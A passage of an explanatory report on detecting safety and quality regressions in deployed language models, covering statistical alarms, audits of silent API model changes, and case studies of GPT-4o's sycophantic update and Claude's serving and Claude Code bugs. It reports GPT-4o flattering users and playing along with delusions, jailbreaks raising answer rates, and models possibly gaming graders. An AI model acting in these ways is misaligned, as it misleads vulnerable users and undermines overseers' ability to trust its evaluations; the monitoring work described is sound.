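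Teams can use two alerts, one fast and one slower. Unconfirmed flags from the automatic grader are available quickly but include many false positives. In the earlier worked case, doubling the failure rate barely changed the number of flags, but a tenfold rise would increase it from 109 to about 190 per 100,000 replies. The team could therefore use raw flags to detect very large jumps and wait for confirmed failures to detect smaller ones. It should assign each failure to the hour when the chatbot wrote the reply. Otherwise, a backlog that reviewers clear on Monday will look like a surge of harm that day.

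Privacy rules can slow the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company says these controls made it harder to find the examples it needed to reproduce the 2025 bugs. An automatic grader can count failures without showing the text to staff, but someone eventually has to read examples to check the count and find out what went wrong. A team can ask some users in advance for permission to review their conversations, or try to reproduce the fault with staff-written prompts.

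Alerts also cannot detect a regression that affects only chats excluded from the team's data for privacy, such as the temporary chats that OpenAI's data left out.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, but mostly to find a bad passage or conversation rather than a rise in a product's failure rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a CUSUM to detect where in a reply a model starts making things up. A version that learned from data took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm in the cases it caught, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. A version that assumed the data followed a bell curve took 41, so a CUSUM can do worse than a simple rule if its model of normal behaviour is wrong.

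*SafeDream* (2026) applies a CUSUM to the turns of one conversation, where a user may approach a forbidden request in small steps. It scores the risk of each turn, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds up the excess. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also tests monitors on conversations with malicious or toxic content. It measures how often they flag safe conversations, how many unsafe ones they catch, and how far a conversation has gone when they correctly flag it. An operator could use such a monitor to interrupt a conversation, but would need a separate indicator to know whether unsafe conversations are becoming more common.

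The closest test of a service-level alarm comes from Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They monitored a small language model answering a simulated stream of test questions. At each step, the monitor received one correctly labelled answer and 15 labelled by another language model. It used the correct labels to estimate and remove the bias in the other model's labels. It raised an alarm only when the average error rate since the start exceeded the permitted level by more than chance could explain.

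The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the true average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor, which also used machine labels, raised its alarm about 220 steps later, at around step 500. A version that used only the correct labels took about 250 steps. More accurate labelling models shortened the delay further, to about 170 steps with GPT-4.1. False alarms stayed below the 15% target.

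The result is encouraging for teams with few human labels, but wrong answers in this test were far more common than serious harms are in a real product. The monitor also averages over the whole deployment, so it would be slower to flag a regression that follows a long period of good performance.

Monitoring a live product for shifts in refusals and unsafe replies is still mainly a proposal. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that change detection should become a central tool for this and describes how to set it up, but reports no experiment. None of these studies shows how quickly an alarm would detect a rise in harmful replies to real users, or how many false alarms staff would have to investigate.

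### User complaints

User complaints can reveal faults that a team's own tests miss. Users began reporting worse replies from Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports had become frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate, and it found three bugs. In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code, but neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The company says it was able to find the causes because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

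A team can chart complaints as an indicator, because they are often numerous enough to show small changes. If a product sends a million replies a day and users report one in 1,000, the team gets about 1,000 reports a day, and chance moves that number by only about 32. A 10% rise would stand out, although news stories and changes to the feedback button also affect the total. The team should attach the model version, app version and server pool to each report, and keep a dated list of every change to the product. In 2025, Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes.

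User complaints are a weaker signal of harm than of poor quality. A programmer notices broken code and has a reason to report it, but someone who wanted help with a crime won't complain about getting it, and someone in a crisis may not complain about anything. A drop in complaints may even mean that a filter is blocking less, since users do complain about refusals. The team should count reports of harmful replies separately from reports of refusals and poor answers, and shouldn't treat a week with few complaints as evidence that the product is safe.

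## Detecting changes in a model run by someone else

A developer that runs its own model can investigate a rise in complaints by searching its server logs and its list of recent changes. Many companies with AI products can't, because they use a model through another company's application programming interface (API). They send a prompt and receive text, sometimes with a little extra data. They can't inspect the weights or serving software, and the provider may change either without telling them. Researchers who study commercial models have the same problem.

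### Who made the change

Customers can test a new version before they switch if the provider announces it under a new name, but a provider can also make a silent change to a model and keep the same name. It might update the weights, store them at lower precision to save money (quantisation), edit a filter or move to different processors. Customers also cause changes when they edit their system prompt or the documents the model searches. Zhou notes that a product's behaviour can change in these ways while its own code stays the same.

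*AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After a silent update, it sometimes fails to follow this instruction, and nobody notices the pattern for weeks because there is no error message. *AI Assurance* describes changing the model and the prompt at the same time as the riskiest option for a customer, and recommends testing each change alone before testing both together.

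A customer can separate its own changes from the provider's by regularly sending a few test prompts straight to the API, without its system prompt or documents. If the replies to those prompts change, the customer's edits can't be the cause.

### Rerunning a frozen test suite

The simplest method is to run a frozen test suite on a schedule and compare the pass rates. *ChatLog* (2023), an early example, gave ChatGPT questions from 21 language benchmarks every month and some questions every day. *PRISM* (2026), a testing system for customer-service chatbots, reruns its full suite every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, PRISM drafts a repaired prompt for the operator to review.

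That rule is too sensitive for a model whose replies vary by chance. If each of 100 tests passes 99% of the time, at least one will fail on 63% of days. It is better to track the overall pass rate, or the share of changed outcomes that Abbas and colleagues propose.

Frequent runs are also expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a public project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A suite can also miss any change in behaviour that its prompts don't cover, but it does measure something the customer cares about.

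### The 2023 ChatGPT study and its critics

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known use of fixed questions, compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code passes its tests as written | 52% | 10% |
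| Code passes after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answers the same questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Gives an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt) but no evidence of lost capability (what it is able to do). In the code results, for example, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running, but the code itself was correct more often.

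The first version of the study used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version of the model almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". In their view, both versions were guessing, and only their usual answer had changed.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers, and the table shows those results. The March version still scored 84%, which can be reconciled with the criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range where about 95% of non-prime numbers have one. The March version may therefore have been good at finding small factors and defaulted to "prime" when it found none.

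A harm rate measures behaviour, not capability, so a chatbot that stops refusing to explain suicide methods has regressed even if it is still able to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that changed behaviour can break a product even if no capability is lost. On the sensitive questions, GPT-4 became more cautious, while GPT-3.5 went from answering 2% to answering 8%, though with only 100 questions the GPT-3.5 difference could be chance.

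The study also compared dated snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time, so it shows how much two known versions can differ. It isn't evidence of an unannounced change, although later papers sometimes cite it as if it were.

### Comparing samples of text

A customer can also look for changes without deciding which replies are good. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The customer collects replies to the same prompts from today's API and from a reference, such as the same API last month or a downloaded copy of an open model. A statistical test then checks whether both samples could have come from the same model.

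Their main test used 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of 10 continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. It measures the distance between the two samples as

$$\text{distance} = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two reference replies to a prompt, $z$ and $z'$ are two replies from the API, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose that replies from the same source match at 20 positions on average, but a reference reply and an API reply match at only 14. The distance is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. To test whether chance could produce this distance, the customer pools the two samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance for each split.

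In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, and Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 was. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited providers, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

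Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got weaker results with the same test, which detected quantisation of smaller models less than 20% of the time. They also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version, but these did no better than guessing. A dishonest provider could make detection even harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising well-known test prompts and answering those with the model it claims to serve.

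If the model is open, the customer can do most of the testing on its own computers. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one reply per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy, then ranks the API's reply among the local ones by probability. If both run the same model, every rank should be equally likely.

More recent systems monitor endpoints continuously. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests every few hours. It converts the replies to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text, and measures how far they are from the baseline embeddings. It adds up the evidence over successive checks and sets a new baseline whenever it flags a change.

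The researchers tested the monitor by secretly altering a model they hosted. It detected changes to the model family, version, serving software and quantisation at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November triggered an alert, which may mean that the service was always variable rather than that it kept changing. Because the researchers built the monitor, an independent test would be more convincing.

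### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply, which makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a certain first word from 50% to 40%. A customer who can only count how many replies start with that word would need nearly 400 replies from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. A customer who receives the probabilities can see the drop almost directly.

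Chauvin and colleagues turned this into a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in return. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages about ten responses from each period. Its statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens seen. Shuffling the responses again shows how large $S$ could get by chance.

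On 290 altered versions of five small open models, the token-probability test scored a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a 100-question algebra test and 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the token-probability test's clearest advantage is its cost. At GPT-4.1 prices, sending its prompts once an hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra test and $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

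They then tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They flagged only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above the usual variation, but had no way to check how many of the 37 were real. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to their questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Many customers can't use this method because it requires token probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, returned them. Anthropic's API didn't return them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. Checking one token can also miss a change that appears only later in the reply, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

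*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature zero. The model outputs sometimes one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that it always outputs the same one. To find these prompts, the method tries very short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check.

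Three identical answers to one tied prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an evenly tied pair produces them a quarter of the time. All five prompts would each give three identical answers by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks. In tests on small open models, the method scored a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest text-only competitor cost $67 and reached 88%.

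The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The method doesn't work if the API hides the model's reasoning, because the customer can't see the first token. In a separate search, the researchers found no usable prompts for about a fifth of endpoints.

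| Method | What it compares | New requests per check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen test suite | Pass rates | Hundreds or thousands | Behaviour outside the suite |
| Model Equality Testing | Matching tokens in replies | About 250 | Slight loss of precision, partial substitution |
| Stability Monitor | Embeddings of short replies | 800 | Small setting changes, at first |
| Token probabilities | Average log probability of the first token | About 10 | Changes later in the reply |
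| Tied prompts | Which first token the model picks | 15 | Models with hidden reasoning |

### A function that passed one day and failed the next

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) argued that companies should treat a hosted model like any other supplier's component. The customer would write down what the model has to do, test each kind of risk separately, and block an update that misses a threshold. For a coding assistant, the customer might require more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, every structured output to have a valid format, and no security violations.

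The researchers tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand through Anthropic's website. Claude Sonnet 4's output for one database function passed all its tests one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. Sonnet 4.5's output was stable on both days. They suggest that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure.

Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. The researchers also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. If Sonnet 4 wrote unsafe code 20% of the time on both days, and they ran the prompt four times a day, they would see four passes on the first day and at least one failure on the second about a quarter of the time. Fifty runs a day would have made the two explanations much easier to tell apart. The website also doesn't show the exact model version or let users fix the settings.

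The proposal is still useful for announced updates, which a customer can test before adopting. A silent change takes effect before the customer can block it, so the customer can only respond afterward, for example by switching models or editing the prompt.

### From a change to a safety regression

Detecting that a model has changed is easy because almost any update shifts the probabilities of many tokens. Each reply to a harmless prompt therefore provides some evidence, and ten one-token requests may be enough. But showing that the rate of harmful replies has doubled from 10 per 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of graded replies from each period. Neither of Chauvin's field studies measured whether the changed endpoints had become less safe.

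The size of a change in a model's outputs isn't a reliable guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between their outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Moving a model to different hardware could set off an alarm without affecting safety.

The kind of change can also be hard to identify. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit meant to detect a substituted model while ignoring harmless adjustments to the same one. The audit flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of changes to how much the model reasons before answering.

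The cheap change detectors will miss some safety regressions. For example, if a provider accidentally switches off a separate filter that blocks harmful replies, the model will still respond to the letter "x" exactly as before. A customer should therefore run a suite of harmful and borderline prompts on a schedule, and use the detectors to decide when to run it early.

The customer also has to collect and store baseline replies in advance, because it can't get more from the old model after a silent change. Public conversation datasets such as WildChat can supply ordinary prompts.

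### What pinned versions and notices settle

Many providers sell version-pinned endpoints, often with a date in the name, which customers take as a promise that the model will stay the same. Some evidence suggests that these models do stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues' token-probability test found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints, including a dated version of GPT-4o that they tracked from June to December 2025. But their threshold was high enough that the test could miss small changes, and the filters, serving software or processors around the model may still change under a pinned name.

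An open model's name is an even less reliable guide to what a provider is running, although anyone can download the weights. Each provider decides how to serve the model, and two providers can offer different versions under the same name. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models.

A change notice gives a customer a date and a likely cause to check an alarm against. It can't show how the change affects the customer's own product. Chishti and colleagues point out that release notes describe general improvements and rarely cover a particular application's needs. Customers can also miss a notice. Anyone who missed Together AI's entry about the Mistral model would have kept receiving normal-looking replies from a model they had never tested. The absence of a notice is weak evidence that a model hasn't changed, given how the providers answered Chauvin and colleagues.

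Pinned versions also expire. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months and required developers to update regularly. A customer can therefore run the old and new versions side by side only until the old one is retired. If the new version is less safe, the customer can add its own filter or change provider, but it can't keep the old version. A customer that needs a model to stay the same for years would have to run an open model on its own servers, and would then be responsible for every change to those servers.

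## Three regressions that reached users, and why monitoring missed them

Developers with full access to their own models also miss regressions. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released changes that made their products worse for days or weeks. The first of the three cases below, in which GPT-4o flattered its users, concerns safety-related behaviour. The other two concern the quality of Claude's answers and code, and Anthropic doesn't report that either made harmful replies more common. They are useful because they are the most detailed public accounts of an AI developer failing to detect a regression, and because the same checks could miss a fault that weakened a model's refusals.

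### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It thought a new training reward based on users' ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

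The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose this version, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version while others kept the old one. A candidate that employees called HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

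Before a launch, OpenAI's staff also do a "vibe check", chatting with the new model to see how it feels to use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and employees created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI describes the warning more vaguely. It says that some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but that sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of the hands-on testing and some testers worried more about tone and style. In both accounts, the company launched HH because the users who tried it liked it.

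OpenAI had no measurement to weigh against that enthusiasm. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring (copying a user's views or mood), but this work wasn't yet part of the launch process. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

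The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday started a rollback that took about 24 hours, so some users had the new version for up to five days. OpenAI didn't publish what share of replies were sycophantic. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put weekly users at 500 million.

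Withdrawing HH didn't end the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company stayed with GG to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. Because of the baseline problem described earlier, comparing HH with GG would have understated how far ChatGPT had moved from its older behaviour.

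There had been signs of trouble since March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT; nine were hospitalised and three died. Cases gathered by journalists can't show how often this happened or how much the chatbot contributed. But HH was online too briefly to explain most of them, which suggests that five days is a poor measure of how long users were exposed to this kind of behaviour.

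### Claude's serving bugs, August and September 2025

Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of processor, through its own platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. In August 2025, it introduced three bugs that overlapped in time.

| Bug | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, with the rollout complete by 18 September |
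| Replies contained out-of-place characters | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Software dropped the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud, the share never exceeded 0.18%.

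Far more people encountered the bug than these percentages suggest. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad replies while others saw nothing wrong.

The character bug came from a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's processors. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

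The history of the token-selection bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software for Google's processors sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they corrected the precision problem. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding another fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Turning on debugging tools could change the outcome, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

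Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small canary releases. These missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. To see how noise can hide such a fault, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and Claude normally gets 80% right. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, eight questions would reach the wrong servers, so the score would fall by less than a point even if Claude got all eight wrong. In the worst hour, 160 questions would be misrouted. If Claude's accuracy on those fell from 80% to 70%, the total score would drop by 1.6 points, which is still hard to tell from chance in a single run.

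Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It fixed the routing logic 30 days after the bug began. The company also had difficulty deciding when the incident was over. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's public status log, listed two issues as resolved. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by one of them. The later postmortem says the routing fix finished rolling out to Anthropic's own platform only by 16 September.

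### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caused the next decline. Anthropic gives no figures for the share of users affected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had waited so long for replies that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic accepted that tradeoff. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and it restored the high setting on 7 April, after 34 days.

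The caching bug began on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to make sessions cheaper to resume by deleting old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour, but the program mistakenly deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of the reasons for its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

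The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took over a week, and the fix came on 10 April, 15 days after the bug began.

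On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

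Some users did their own analysis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm all of her findings, but the symptoms fit the causes it identified. An audit like hers doesn't require access to Anthropic's servers, and a developer could track the ratio of research to editing as an indicator.

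LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the decline and argues that developers need information during an incident. It also says that Anthropic degraded the product silently. That criticism is unfair in the case of the effort change, which Anthropic explained in a message inside the program, but it fits the other two regressions better.

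### What was missing in each case

| Fault | Missing element | What could plausibly have caught it | What would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | No indicator | Grading replies from the old and new versions for sycophancy | Server alerts, user ratings, more tests of other harms |
| Claude's routing bug | Diluted slice | Sending the same test prompts to every server pool | An average over all traffic |
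| Claude's character bug | Insensitive indicator | An automatic check for unexpected scripts | Benchmarks that score only the final answer |
| Claude's token-selection bug | Insensitive indicator | Comparing live token probabilities with an exact calculation | Rerunning one prompt a few times |
| Claude Code's caching bug | Wrong configuration tested | Resuming an idle session in the public version | Tests that always start a new session |
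| Claude Code's prompt line | Insensitive indicator | A broader test suite, run with and without the line | The original test suite |

OpenAI could have checked GPT-4o for sycophancy by grading the replies it was already collecting in its A/B test. If sycophantic replies had doubled from 5% to 10%, about 430 graded replies from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the increase, so sample size wasn't the obstacle. Measuring user approval more precisely would have made the error worse, because it would have strengthened the evidence that people liked being flattered.

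It is less clear what one sycophancy test would have found. Steven Adler, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, raises this question in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* and argues that having the right tests is only part of the answer. Syco-bench, a public benchmark, tests whether a model sides with the user in an argument, mirrors the user's position, favours ideas attributed to the user, or plays along with delusions. Results on the four tests are only weakly related, so a model could do well on one and badly on another. A team would probably need several indicators, and someone would have to compare the results with those of a version older than GG.

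Using deployment simulation to search for untracked failures might also have helped. But OpenAI has shown this search working only for calculator hacking in its reasoning models, and GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers.

The routing bug is a strong argument for measuring each server pool separately, as the earlier slice calculation showed. A program could have detected the character bug with almost no statistics by checking for Thai letters in replies to English questions, as long as it excluded requests for translation. The token-selection bug was harder to catch. The faulty operation returned correct results when Anthropic's engineers ran it on ordinary processors, which gave them a reference for comparison. But the comparison would have had to use the live service's batch sizes, because a single test request might never have triggered the fault.

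The caching bug shows the limits of testing in a simplified copy of the product. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught a server setup that lacked the software for reading the model's tool calls. However, the simulation replaces tools that store or change data with made-up responses, so it doesn't test behavior that depends on stored data. A similar simulation of Claude Code would have missed the caching bug unless it also reproduced an hour of idleness followed by several turns.

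Ordinary operations data might have revealed this bug sooner. Deleting the reasoning also stopped the service from reusing its stored copy of the conversation, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A chart of how often resumed sessions failed to use the stored copy would probably have shown a jump soon after 26 March.

The prompt line needed a larger or more varied test. If the line lowered the task success rate from 70% to 67%, a comparison of two separate samples would need about 3,800 tasks per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Pairing the results task by task would reduce that number, but a suite of a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop.

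The effort change doesn't belong in the table because Anthropic's tests detected a decline, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. Agreeing on a non-inferiority margin in advance would have forced it to decide how much intelligence it was willing to give up. A small release that offered users both settings might have shown which they preferred.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates.

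There is good evidence that OpenAI started measuring sycophancy. *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives scores on a fixed set of conversations of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on live traffic, the newer model's share of sycophantic replies was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a good test score alone could mean that the model had learned to score well with the grader. The drop in live traffic makes a real improvement more likely, unless the same grader produced both results. The card gives only the relative change in live traffic, which isn't enough to calculate an error budget.

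Other developers and evaluations now test for similar problems. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two companies tested each other's public models for sycophancy and other problems. In April, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but not checking for it before launches. By October, it had created an evaluation set for it, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. But the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues forecast for GPT-5.4 include emotional reliance and not sycophancy.

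It is harder to establish whether these measurements can stop a launch. OpenAI says that deployment simulation has informed its release decisions, but gives no examples. The GPT-5 card reports that the main non-reasoning model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two kinds of disallowed content, threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI released it anyway and promised improvements, noting that the sexual-exploitation failures were of low severity. Commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end, and daily return was one of the measures that had favoured HH.

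After the serving bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It had also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Some of these measures may have worked. Anthropic says that when complaints about Claude Code began in 2026, it could immediately confirm that its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected, although it doesn't explain how. The faults were in the surrounding product, which those checks apparently didn't cover, and complaints were again hard to interpret at first.

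After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public version. It promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a later test with that access, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but the company already knew where the bug was, and the test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes.

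It is too early to judge most of these promises from public evidence. InfoQ repeats a user's claim that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic removed its line. The user quotes the phrase "short and concise", which isn't in the line Anthropic published, so the company may have removed that line but left other, similar instructions.

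## What happens after an alert

After an alert, the team has to confirm that the regression is real, judge its severity, contain the harm, find the cause and add a test that would catch the fault if it recurred. These steps often overlap because people keep using the product while engineers investigate.

### Confirming the alert

Suppose a chatbot with 100 million turns a day has a baseline of 10 harmful replies per 100,000, and the latest measurement is 25. If the rise is real, it adds about 625 harmful replies every hour, so the team should start with the quickest checks.

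Someone should first read a few dozen of the flagged replies. This takes less than an hour and may show that the grader is flagging a new way of wording refusals. The team then runs the current grader on stored replies from the baseline period. If the result is 12 per 100,000 instead of 10, changes in the grader explain a little of the rise. Next, the team reweights the new sample to match the old traffic mix, which might lower the new rate from 25 to 21. On a like-for-like basis, the rate has then risen from 12 to 21, an increase of 75%.

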